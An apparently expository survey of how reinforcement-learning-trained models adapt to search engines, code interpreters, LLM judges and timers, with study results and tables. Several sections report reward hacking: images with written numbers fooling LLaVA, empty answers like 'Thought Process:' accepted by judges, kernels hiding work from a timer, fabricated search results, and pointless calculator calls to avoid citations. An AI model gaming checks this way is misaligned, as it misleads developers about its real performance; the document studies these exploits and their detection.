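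Wen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, separately with each retriever, and let it choose how many queries to send. The number it learned to send differed between the two retrievers. When they removed the option to split a question into several queries, the model's average precision on HotpotQA (which depends on how high the relevant documents rank) fell by 7.1 points with ANCE and 1.3 with BM25. The share of relevant documents found in the top ten fell by about a point with both, so splitting with ANCE mostly improved the ranking. A model trained with BM25 would have gained much less from learning to split.

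Some search engines have their own query language, which gives a model more to learn. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of the same size on the live search services of PubMed, which covers medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov. Both accept Boolean queries, in which AND, OR and brackets control how terms combine. Training rewarded the model based on recall within the first 3,000 results. The trained model reached 65.1% recall on papers and 63.2% on trials, compared with 10.4% and 18.0% for the users' original queries. The untrained model did worse than the original queries.

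An earlier model that had learned from reference queries, partly written by people, reached 24.7% and 32.1%. Jiang and colleagues think reinforcement learning found patterns that suit the engines and wouldn't occur to an expert. Much of the skill must be knowledge of medical terms and synonyms, which would be useful with any engine, but the Boolean syntax is useful only where the engine supports it. E5 would process the same query as unusual prose full of brackets. The researchers chose the format for each engine in advance, though, and asked for ordinary language with dense retrievers, so the model learned to use the Boolean syntax well but didn't discover it.

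In a separate test with BM25, the model put a guess at the answer into its query for 41.5% of questions in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but for only 4.6% in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. When Jiang and colleagues used another model to remove the guesses, performance on TriviaQA dropped sharply. Both sets of questions were tested with the same engine, so the habit also depends on the questions and on how often the model can answer them without searching. The habit would also be risky with an engine whose index contains many pages supporting a wrong guess.

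What counts as a good query can depend on how the engine was trained. BGE had been trained on data from several of the collections that Jiang and colleagues used for testing. On one of them, a fact-checking set called FEVER, GPT-4o's rewrites raised BM25's score from 44.2 to 53.9 but lowered BGE's from 82.5 to 73.8. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the rewrites strayed from the kind of query BGE had learned to handle. Their own model, which had been trained with the retriever, raised BGE's score to 84.1. Similarly, BiDAF had been trained on the original clues, and one of the safer strategies for its rewriter was to change them as little as possible.

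### What a code interpreter teaches

Code gives a model less freedom than a search query, because an interpreter rejects a program with a syntax error. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics with Python. The model first imitated written solutions in which code and its output replaced some of the calculations. It then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Its code ran in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment), which returned either the output or an error message.

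On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 67.0% of answers right. It had scored 40.9% after the imitation stage, and a version trained by reinforcement learning on text alone scored 40.0%. The large gain therefore came from practice with a working interpreter.

By the end of that practice, the model used code in nearly 98% of its answers. Its programs grew almost five times longer, and it started writing them earlier in its solutions. Its answers got shorter overall, from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, which Feng and colleagues attribute to code replacing long written calculations. The model also learned to read an error message and repair its program. Feng and colleagues did not reward code for running, so this habit must have spread because it led to right answers.

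A 98% rate of interpreter use may be close to ideal for competition problems, where a quick program can often check every case. But the reward didn't penalize calls, so the model had no incentive to skip unnecessary ones. Training also had no penalty for moving away from the original model (β was zero, in the notation of the previous section), so nothing pulled it back towards written reasoning. The comparison with the text-only version doesn't show whether the trained model still reasons well without the interpreter, because the text-only version is a different model. Running the trained model without the interpreter would test this directly. Another test could use problems where the difficulty lies in setting up the calculation, since a program that runs without errors can still compute the wrong thing.

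The number of calls allowed is also part of the interface. *ToRL* (2025) trained models to use an interpreter by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. Raising the limit on calls per problem improved the results considerably but made training much more expensive. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the limit low, which encourages the model to put as much as it can into each program. If the limit were later raised, the model might not use the extra calls.

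Other habits come from the format. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026) repeated ReTool's method as a comparison, and kept the prompt from the imitation stage during reinforcement learning so that the model would retain what it had learned. That prompt specifies the markers around code and output, and requires complete scripts with the necessary imports.

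Some interpreters keep variables from one call to the next, as a notebook does. A model used to writing complete scripts would waste a little time there by repeating its imports and calculations, but its code would still run. A model trained in a notebook would have more trouble in a sandbox that starts afresh on each call. It has learned to define a variable in one call and use it three calls later, and in the sandbox that later call fails. Notebooks also display the value of the last line automatically, while a script shows only what it prints, so the same model might run a correct calculation and get nothing back.

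A model that has learned to repair its code could recover from the missing variable, because Python's error message names it. Empty output is harder to recover from because it comes with no message. Similarly, if a package is missing, the model gets a clear error and can try another, but if a sandbox stops a slow program without explanation, the model has no indication of what went wrong. ReTool's AIME scores measure the model and its interpreter together, and don't separate programming skill from familiarity with these details. Separating them would require a swap test with a second interpreter, and the untrained model as a control.

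## When does fitting a tool become exploiting it?

A model that writes complete scripts because its sandbox resets on each call has adapted to the sandbox in an acceptable way. Making up search results in the space reserved for retrieved documents, as R1-Searcher did during development, is clearly exploitation. In practice, a behaviour can be called an exploit if it earns points through a flaw or side effect of a component and loses those points when a sound component with the same function replaces it.

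Both parts are necessary. A model trained on PubMed would lose points if its Boolean queries went to E5, but PubMed's engine is designed to handle such queries, so the model is only fitted to that engine. If a search engine failed on any word with a hyphen, a model might learn to leave hyphens out. That habit would exist only because of a flaw, but it would be a harmless workaround, because a sound engine would find the same pages without the hyphens and the model would keep its points.

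Whether a component is sound depends on what its developers want it to do. If its job is to compare answers with a reference, it should accept correct answers and reject wrong ones.

### Numbers written into pictures

An early case comes from image generation. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. In some experiments, LLaVA, a fixed model that describes images in words, answered a question such as "what is happening in this image?" The reward was the similarity in meaning between LLaVA's description and the prompt.

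Some prompts asked for a certain number of animals. Stable Diffusion learned to write something like the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One image shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of how many animals there were. Researchers had described this weakness to typographic attacks in 2021, before LLaVA existed. A scorer that counted the animals would give no credit for the letters, so this is an exploit by both parts of the criterion.

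The trick is obvious to anyone who looks at the pictures, but it can't be detected from the reward alone. Black and colleagues had no general remedy, so for each method they manually chose the last saved version of the model before its pictures began to deteriorate.

The same scorer also produced a borderline case. With prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the pictures came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest this may have happened because pictures of animals doing human activities are probably more often cartoons than photographs in Stable Diffusion's original training data. Another possible reason they give is that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily.

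If the second reason is right, the cartoon style raises the score through a side effect of LLaVA. But the picture still shows a dolphin on a bike, and a sound scorer would give it credit for that. A picture can therefore earn most of its points properly, while the extra points a cartoon gets over an equally faithful photograph come from a weakness of the scorer. Having both LLaVA and human raters score cartoons and photographs of the same scenes would show how large that extra is.

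Whichever reason is right, training made higher-scoring pictures more likely, which is also how it produced the misspelled turtles. Asking what the model intended therefore wouldn't settle the matter.

The criterion doesn't cover failures that come from a badly chosen goal. Black and colleagues rewarded an image model for making pictures that were hard to compress as JPEG files, and the model eventually produced pure noise. Noise is hard for any good compressor to shrink, so replacing JPEG with another format would change little.

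### Judges that accept empty answers

Exact matching can reject reasonable answers, as it did with "Weezer" and "The Blue Album". Developers therefore often use a second language model, called a *judge*, to decide whether an answer agrees with the reference. The judge is usually frozen, and the trained model's reward depends entirely on its verdicts.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run where this went badly wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw the question, the response and the reference answer, and replied YES or NO. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply.

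The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases its whole response was "Thought Process:", and the rest were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

Zhao and colleagues tested how widespread the flaw was by giving twelve judges ten strings of this kind, including punctuation marks, a single space and the word "Solution" in four languages. None of the strings answers a question, so every acceptance is an error. A judge's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The first two columns below show results on MATH, a set of school-level mathematics problems, and the third shows the average over all ten strings and five sets of questions.

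| Judge | "Thought process:" on MATH | Blank space on MATH | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (used in training) | 87.8% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 23.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.7% | 92.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.3% | 91.2% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 29.0% | 14.6% |
| o1 | 10.8% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% |
| General-Verifier | 55.2% | 66.8% | 9.7% |
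| Omni-Judge | 38.6% | 49.4% | 14.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The last five judges had extra training for grading, and the others are general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025. The flaw extends beyond the judge used in training, though its size varies widely, even between two Qwen models.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, ignoring the response. This would explain why hiding the question from Qwen2.5-72B cut its average false-positive rate on MATH from 78.7% to 2.8%. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, and in such subjects a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five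 verdicts lowered the overall average false-positive rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Further training of the judge was the repair that worked. Other researchers had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 graded responses to make Multi-sub RM. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions from GPT-4o-mini, cut each off after its first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the 160,000 responses. They trained Master-RM-7B on the combined set. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary grading data, which had already brought the average false-positive rate down to 1.1%. The extra examples helped mainly with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Master-RM-7B also agreed with human graders about as well as Multi-sub RM did, so it hadn't simply become stricter overall.

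These results cover a fixed list of strings, and a model in training may find others. Zhao and colleagues searched for sentences similar to the ones they already had and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half the problems in a grade-school arithmetic set.

### How training finds a flaw

A judge may accept dozens of empty answers, but a model trained with it will usually settle on one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a simple explanation for which ones. Training can only reinforce a string if the model sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure both rates before training and multiply them to get what they call *exposure*:

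exposure = N · p · FPR

N is the number of responses in a training step, p is the probability that the model writes the string, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. If a model writes a lone "{" in 1% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the model is rewarded for it about 1.5 times in a step of 256 responses, the number used in their experiments.

The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using seven different judges and tracking 14 kinds of empty answer. The untrained model almost never wrote any of these (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained a controlled share of each. The model then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first empty answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. In the main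 runs, the model never exploited an empty answer with an exposure below 1.92.

The formula has no term for what the model knows or wants. A string the model writes by accident spreads if the judge rewards it often enough. Because the starting point was artificial, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary model would write such strings. But in the run Zhao and colleagues describe, the model came to write "Thought Process:" without any such preparation.

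The difficulty of the problems mattered as well. All of the exploitation took place on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about one time in six. With GRPO, a rewarded response in a group of eight attempts has an advantage of

√( 7(1 − q) / 8q )

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If an empty answer is the only accepted response of the eight, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, it is about 0.5. An exploit therefore gets its strongest push on the questions where honest attempts mostly fail.

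In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the strings, and each time the model exploited a different one. A judge's general accuracy didn't prevent exploitation either. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it was made from (0.979 against 0.933), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. On hard problems, the model being trained exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original in one of three.

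It is also unclear how much a stronger judge would help. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within model families, weaker judges tend to be exploited faster. But when Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 judges, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more empty answers than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

### Code that fools a stopwatch

The flawed component can also be a measuring tool. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The reward was a reference program's running time divided by the new program's, so code that took half as long scored 2. The tasks and timing method came from KernelBench, a collection of 250 kernel-writing problems.

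A GPU can run several queues of operations, called streams, at once. KernelBench's timer recorded a program's start and end only on the main stream. The model learned to write code that moved work onto additional streams, so the timer stopped while the GPU was still working. Of the 250 programs, 82 did this, which made the code look 18 times faster overall even though the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream to finish. They note that detecting such exploits often takes careful human inspection.

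GitHub users spotted another exploit. Some programs returned an object that looked like a finished result but did its calculation only when something read it. The correctness check triggered the calculation after the clock had stopped, so the result passed without the calculation being timed. To prevent this, Li and colleagues now check that the output is an ordinary block of numbers already stored in memory. They also had a second model inspect the code after any sudden jump in reward, and limited how much a single very high score could influence training.

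With the repaired timer, the mean speedup on the A100, the GPU used in training, was 3.12x and the median was 1.42x. The same code averaged speedups between 2.38x and 3.85x on four other kinds of GPU, so much of the remaining gain appears to be real optimization. But running the code on another GPU would not have exposed the false speedup, because the old timer would have missed the extra streams there too.

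### Tool calls with no real use

OpenAI's tests for deceptive behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking include one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour its earlier research had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, a deployed model. The calculator itself seems to have worked correctly.

A calculator that gives correct sums has no flaw for a model to exploit, so any flaw is more likely to be in how the answers were scored. For example, a rule that gives credit simply for using a tool gives as much credit for a pointless sum as for a real search. R1-Searcher's first training stage had a rule like this, a bonus for searching, which its developers dropped for the second stage.

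*Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls the broader pattern "tool-call hacking". An agent makes correctly formatted calls and gets the answers right, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. One sign is that the agent keeps repeating the same kind of call. A direct test would be to replace the tool's output with nonsense and see whether the answers change. Unchanged answers wouldn't prove an exploit, because if training gives no reward for calls, as in ReTool, a call that doesn't affect the answer only wastes time.

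*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) proposes a penalty for each tool call that a competent model wouldn't need to answer the question. GPT-5 Nano, a small language model, identifies these calls from the question, the type of tool and the model's input to the tool. The penalty discourages unnecessary calls, but it also adds another fixed judge to the system. A model might learn to write unnecessary calls that GPT-5 Nano misclassifies as necessary.

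### Shared flaws and the swap test

A swap test can expose an exploit only if the replacement lacks the flaw. A model that answered every MATH problem with "Thought process:" would score 87.8% with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, based on the false-positive rates reported by Zhao and colleagues. Swapping in Llama 3 70B would raise the score by 0.9 points to 88.7%, so the exploit would look like a skill that carries over fully. The score would drop to 22.3% with GPT-4o and to 0.3% with Multi-sub RM, which is close to the model's true score of zero.

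Running the untrained model with both judges helps to separate fit from a difference in quality, but this control wouldn't reveal the problem either. An untrained model that rarely writes "Thought process:" would get an ordinary score from both judges, and the trained model would seem to have improved equally with each.

The other exploits have the same weakness, though the replacement that would miss them varies. The entries for the picture and the calculator are inferences from how those exploits work.

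| Exploit | A replacement that would miss it | A replacement that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Number written into a picture | Another model that trusts writing in images | A program that counts objects |
| "Thought process:" as an answer | Llama 3 70B | Multi-sub RM |
| Work moved to extra streams | Another GPU with the same timer | A timer that waits for all streams |
| Pointless calculator call | Another calculator | A scorer that ignores or penalizes needless calls |

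The best replacement therefore works differently from the original. Lyu and colleagues used such a check in their experiments, a rule-based program, hidden from the model, that compared the final number in each response with the reference. They counted a response as exploitation only if it was one of the empty answers, the judge accepted it and the program rejected it. This comes close to applying the two-part criterion. The program agreed with a human check on 195 of 200 responses, and the other five were correct answers in the wrong format.

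But such a program is only possible when answers have a simple form, and developers use judges mainly when answers are more complex. This makes an independent check hardest to build for the tasks that depend most on judges. On VerifyBench, which tests how well graders recognize correct answers in several formats, a rule-based checker was correct 67% of the time, and the best judges were correct about 95% of the time.

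A second scorer that measures something slightly different can give a rough warning of exploitation. Black and colleagues trained an image model on a scorer called ImageReward and also tracked a separate rating of how attractive the pictures were. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the attractiveness rating began to fall within 25,000 reward queries. But because the two scorers measure different things, the pictures may have become less attractive without the model exploiting ImageReward.

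The flaw is worse in some judges than in others. Of the seven that Lyu and colleagues tested, xVerify, a small model made for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model from 2026, accepted essentially only one of them. The instructions given to a judge may matter as much as the choice of model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 24% of MATH problems in Zhao and colleagues' tests and on 86% of problems in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different sets of problems, so the difference in prompts may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who changes only the prompt of a frozen judge may in effect be replacing the component.

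## What happens when the search engine is replaced?

Developers often train a search agent with one engine and run it with another, usually because training with live web search is expensive. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SearchGym*, estimated that one pass through 30,000 training questions, with eight attempts per question and about three searches per attempt, would take roughly 720,000 calls to a commercial search service and cost more than $500. A local retriever over a copy of Wikipedia avoids that cost, so many agents don't use a web search engine until after training.

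### Training with four different engines

The most direct evidence on engine swaps comes from Jin and colleagues, who in 2025 trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO four times, changing only the search engine. Each engine returned three passages per query from the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One returned random passages, and another was BM25. The other two used E5, one with an exact search through all the passages and one with a faster approximate search that can miss the closest ones.

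They then tested each agent with its own training engine on seven sets of questions, including TriviaQA and PopQA.

| Engine | Average recall | TriviaQA | PopQA | Average exact match, seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0% | 49.4% | 17.7% | 24.1% |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 60.7% | 32.2% | 35.2% |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 62.1% | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 63.8% | 45.7% | 43.0% |

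The agents also differed in how often they learned to search. The agent given random passages stopped searching, and the one trained with E5 settled on a moderate number of searches. The agent trained with BM25 searched more and more as training went on, which Jin and colleagues attribute to BM25 often missing the relevant passage on the first attempt.

One example question asks which American animator's style the 1991 French film *Delicatessen* follows. The agent trained with random passages answered "Tim Burton" from memory. The agent trained with BM25 searched three times, at one point getting a page about delicatessen shops, and gave up. The agent trained with E5 found the film's page with its first query, searched once more, and gave the reference answer, Terry Gilliam.

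The agent that stopped searching scored 24.1%, which is roughly what the model can do from memory. Search-R1 reports a similar 27.6% for a model of the same size trained without an engine. The benefit of a good engine depends on what the model already remembers, so the gap between random passages and exact E5 is 14 points on TriviaQA and 28 on PopQA.

These scores don't show whether the BM25 agent is a worse searcher or just has a worse engine.

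### Each agent with each engine

Jin and colleagues separated the two by running three of the agents with every engine except the random one, and with Google Search. Google charges for searches, so they used a small benchmark of 512 questions. It combines Bamboogle (125 questions that each need more than one fact), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and part of SimpleQA (189 short factual questions). The last column below is the plain average of the scores on the three sets.

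| Tested with | Trained with | Bamboogle | GPQA | SimpleQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | BM25 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 24.3% | 26.5% |
| BM25 | E5, approximate | 24.0% | 29.8% | 27.0% | 26.9% |
| BM25 | E5, exact | 31.2% | 31.3% | 24.9% | 29.1% |
| E5, approximate | BM25 | 43.2% | 29.3% | 15.9% | 29.5% |
| E5, approximate | E5, approximate | 40.0% | 28.8% | 16.9% | 28.6% |
| E5, approximate | E5, exact | 40.0% | 29.8% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
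| E5, exact | BM25 | 42.4% | 32.3% | 25.9% | 33.5% |
| E5, exact | E5, approximate | 44.0% | 27.3% | 25.4% | 32.2% |
| E5, exact | E5, exact | 42.4% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 32.6% |
| Google | BM25 | 49.6% | 31.3% | 54.0% | 45.0% |
| Google | E5, approximate | 52.8% | 33.3% | 60.3% | 48.8% |
| Google | E5, exact | 56.0% | 29.3% | 60.3% | 48.5% |

None of the three agents comes first when tested with the engine it was trained with, which suggests that training did not tie them closely to their engines. The agents trained with BM25 and approximate E5 each have the lowest average of the three on their own engine. With exact E5, the BM25 agent has the highest average.

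Comparing agents that each use a different search engine can be misleading. On Bamboogle, the BM25 agent and the exact-E5 agent both scored 42.4% when using exact E5. The BM25 agent scored 28.0% with BM25, so testing each agent only with its own engine would have made the exact-E5 agent look much more skilled.

Interpreting a drop in score after a swap also requires the control described earlier, an agent trained with the replacement engine. The agent trained with exact E5 loses 3.4 points when switched to BM25, but it still scores 2.6 points higher with that engine than the agent trained with BM25, so the loss seems to come from BM25 being a weaker engine. The BM25 agent gains 7 points when switched to exact E5.

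### How much can 512 questions show?

With 125 questions, a Bamboogle score has a standard error of about 4 points, so most of the differences between agents on that set could be chance. The average over all three sets has a standard error of about 2 points. The agent trained with the test engine never comes first, but this is weak evidence by itself. If the training engine made no difference, each agent would have a one-in-three chance of coming first on the engine it was trained with, so all three would miss first place about 30% of the time.

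A better measure uses all nine combinations of local training and test engines. Agents average 29.2% with the engine they were trained on and 30.2% with the other two. This comparison cancels out differences in the overall quality of the engines, and also differences between the agents, since a training run that happened to go well raises both averages equally.

The estimated disadvantage of using the training engine is about 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.4 if the nine scores are treated as independent. These data are still compatible with a 2-point advantage, but not with a 10-point advantage or the 30-point advantage in the earlier invented example of two engines.

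There are two reasons to think the test is less sensitive than it looks. One is that GPQA scores hardly depend on the engine. They average 29.5% with BM25, 29.3% and 29.5% with the two versions of E5, and 31.3% with Google. GPQA is a four-option test, so guessing alone gives 25%. A third of each average therefore comes from questions where searching seems to make little difference. (Leaving GPQA out doesn't change the main result: the agent trained with the test engine still never comes first.)

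Two of the three engines also use the same retriever, so an agent trained with approximate E5 has had little reason to learn habits that would fail with exact E5. The most important comparison is between BM25 and exact E5, where each agent outscores the other on the engine the other was trained with, by 2.6 and 1.0 points.

The experiment also left out the agent trained with random passages, which was the most likely to have trouble. If that agent never searches, changing the engine would barely affect its score. It would still score about 19 points lower on the seven question sets than the agent trained with exact E5, so the training engine would have done lasting damage that a swap test couldn't detect.

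The improvement with Google is much larger than any of these differences, but it is weak evidence about transfer. Google searches a far larger and newer collection than a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and an agent could benefit from that even if it used Google quite badly. Nearly three quarters of the improvement over exact E5 comes from SimpleQA, where the average rose from 25.9% to 58.2%, probably because many of the answers were missing from the Wikipedia copy or hard to find there.

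The BM25 agent gained less from Google than the other two agents and finished 3 to 4 points behind them. This might be a lasting effect of training with a weaker engine, but the gap is also small enough to be due to chance.

### From a local Wikipedia to the web

Song and colleagues ran a similar test on R1-Searcher. They trained it with a dense retriever, BGE, over a 2019 copy of Wikipedia and then tested it on Bamboogle with Google. They report an improvement of 18.2%. This must be a relative figure, because the agent had answered 66 of the 125 questions correctly with the local engine, and 78 would be an increase of 18.2%. The score therefore rose from 52.8% to 62.4%, or 9.6 percentage points.

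Again, the engine and the collection changed together. Because web pages are long, Song and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini summarize them before the agent read them. The summaries may have made the results look more like the short passages the agent knew from training, and GPT-4o-mini may have done some of the reading that the agent did for itself during training. The test therefore shows that the agent works well in a new search system that includes a second language model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the engine.

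In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) took agents trained to search Wikipedia with E5 and switched them to Google, giving them the top three text snippets for each query. On GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on questions that the SAGE system had generated to require many searches scored 24.0%. Two agents of the same size, each trained on an existing question set, scored 15.6% and 14.6%.

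Xu and colleagues describe this as effective transfer to a new tool. But they give no scores for the same benchmarks with the local engine, so we can't calculate how much the swap changed performance. They also give no scores for the untrained models with Google. The results do suggest that better training questions still help after the engine changes. The same agent had also led on FRAMES, a set of questions answerable from Wikipedia, with 32.3% against 26.2% and 25.0%.

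Even this is uncertain, because the lead on GAIA is only about eight of 103 text-only questions. The three larger agents all scored between 1.6% and 2.6% on BrowseComp, a much harder web-search test. On a set of specialized scientific questions, the agent trained on generated questions came second with 7.0%, behind the top agent's 8.0%.

The baselines in SearchGym include the opposite swap, from the web to a local engine. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of an agent called ASearcher on seven question sets, using the 2018 Wikipedia. The version trained locally averaged 56.6% and the version trained on the live web 54.6%. The web-trained version was level or slightly ahead on the three sets that need a single fact, but 2 to 5 points behind on the four that need several. Unlike the Google tests, this comparison includes an agent trained in the test environment, and it suggests that training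 elsewhere lowered the average score by about 2 points.

SearchGym's own agents faced a larger change between training and testing. They trained on about 3,600 generated documents about invented people and organizations, so they couldn't answer from memory. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 58.6% on the real Wikipedia, slightly above both versions of ASearcher. It had also trained on different questions than ASearcher, ordered from easy to hard, so the invented documents may not explain the lead. A version that started from the instruction-tuned form of the same model averaged only 46.5%. The starting model therefore made a bigger difference than whether ASearcher trained locally or on the web.

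### Changing the documents but not the engine

A new engine usually comes with a new collection of documents. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, changed only the collection. They found that the widely used 2018 Wikipedia corpus lacks 295,331 documents that standard question sets cite as evidence. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on a missing document. They added the documents and trained Qwen3-8B with each version of the corpus, using Search-R1's outcome reward and three variants that also give credit to individual searches.

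They then tested every agent on both versions. The table gives average exact match over 4,125 questions.

| Training method | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on completed | Trained on completed, tested on original | Trained and tested on completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2% | 43.7% | 39.9% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 36.9% | 44.1% | 37.8% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 36.4% | 43.7% | 40.5% | 49.1% |
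| Tree-GRPO | 35.8% | 42.6% | 35.6% | 44.6% |

Agents trained on the original corpus gained about 7 points when they moved to the completed one. But agents trained on the completed corpus scored another 2 to 6 points higher with that corpus.

Training on the original, incomplete corpus apparently produced agents that were weaker on either version. With three of the four methods, they did worse than agents trained on the other version even when tested on the original. They should have had an advantage in that test if the shortfall came from being fitted to the original corpus, so that doesn't seem to be the cause.

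Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward. With the Search-R1 method, the model answered 1,697 of the 3,321 affected questions correctly at least once even though it could not retrieve the evidence, presumably by relying on memory. For 831 of those, every attempt was correct, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The other 866 had both right and wrong attempts, so training on them rewarded lucky guesses over unlucky ones. This is a milder form of what happened with random passages. When they removed the affected questions from training, the choice of training corpus changed scores by only 0.2 to 1.0 points, with no consistent direction.

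There may still be a small effect of fit. In Jin and colleagues' grid, the measure that compares a method's own environment with the other one shows an advantage of 0.7 to 1.1 points for all four methods. This could also be because good search habits help more when more of the answers can be found.

### Why do search agents survive the swap?

Zhao and colleagues' agents did not make up for poor results by searching again. The Search-R1 agent trained on the completed corpus averaged 1.72 searches per question there and 1.74 on the original, where many of the documents were missing. For all eight agents, changing the corpus changed the average by less than 0.1. Agents evidently learn how much to search during training and keep doing so after a swap. The scores hold up because the number of searches matters little for these questions.

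Another finding suggests that the agents had learned little about wording queries for their engine. Zhao and colleagues replayed the trained agents' searches on 2,000 questions and, at each step, asked the untrained model for its own next query given the same history. With three of the four training methods, the untrained model's queries found slightly more of the relevant documents. With Search-R1, recall was 37.2% for the trained agent and 41.7% for the untrained model. Only GiGPO improved recall, from 40.0% for the untrained model to 49.6% for the trained agent.

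Other skills these agents may have learned, such as when to stop searching or how to use what they had read, needn't depend on the engine. The PubMed model of Jiang and colleagues, which was rewarded for recall and trained to write Boolean queries, would probably lose much more performance if its engine were replaced. Most of the evidence that agents lose little after a swap comes from engines that accept ordinary English and from rewards that depend only on the final answer.

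Zhao and colleagues found a much larger loss when they lowered the number of searches allowed. One Search-R1 agent, trained with a limit of eight searches per question, scored 44.3% under that limit and 21.0% under a limit of four. It had been averaging four searches per question, so the lower limit presumably cut off many attempts before they reached an answer. GiGPO's agent rarely searched more than twice, and its score did not fall.

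Raising the search limit at test time didn't help an agent trained with a limit of four. It made 1.7 searches per question and scored 49.5% whether the test allowed four searches or 32. The program around the search engine sets this limit, and changing it lowered the Search-R1 agent's score far more than any of the engine swaps did.

### An agent that writes for the search engine

A language model can also write the pages that a search engine ranks. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained one to do this in *RLRF*. In their contests, five agents start with the same relevant document for a query and rewrite it over 30 rounds. After each round, they see only the order in which a fixed ranking function, or *ranker*, placed the documents. An agent's win rate is the share of rounds in which its document comes first, so five equal agents would each have a win rate of 0.20.

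The training data came from 450 contests between copies of an untrained model. Training raised the probability of the version the ranker had placed first in each round and lowered that of the version placed last. This method, direct preference optimization, differs from the policy gradient, but it still trains only the model and not the ranker.

Mordo and colleagues trained one Mistral agent with an unsupervised version of E5 and another with Contriever, also a dense retriever. They then tested each agent against untrained agents based on different language models, in 50 new contests per ranker.

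| Ranker in training | Ranker in test | Trained agent's win rate | Best untrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, unsupervised | E5, unsupervised | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| E5, unsupervised | E5, supervised | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| E5, unsupervised | Contriever | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| E5, unsupervised | BM25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Contriever | E5, unsupervised | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Contriever | E5, supervised | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Contriever | BM25 | 0.58 | 0.12 |

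Mordo and colleagues conclude that their agents transfer effectively, because the trained agent significantly outperformed its best rival in every swap except the one from E5 to Contriever. But the E5 agent lost most of its advantage when its ranker was replaced, even by another version of E5. It was 40 points above the chance level of 20% with its own ranker, and only 7 to 9 points above it with the others.

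The Contriever agent serves as a control. It won 58% of rounds with BM25 and 44% with supervised E5, so a trained agent can do well with those rankers. The E5 agent's poor results with them must therefore come largely from what it had learned.

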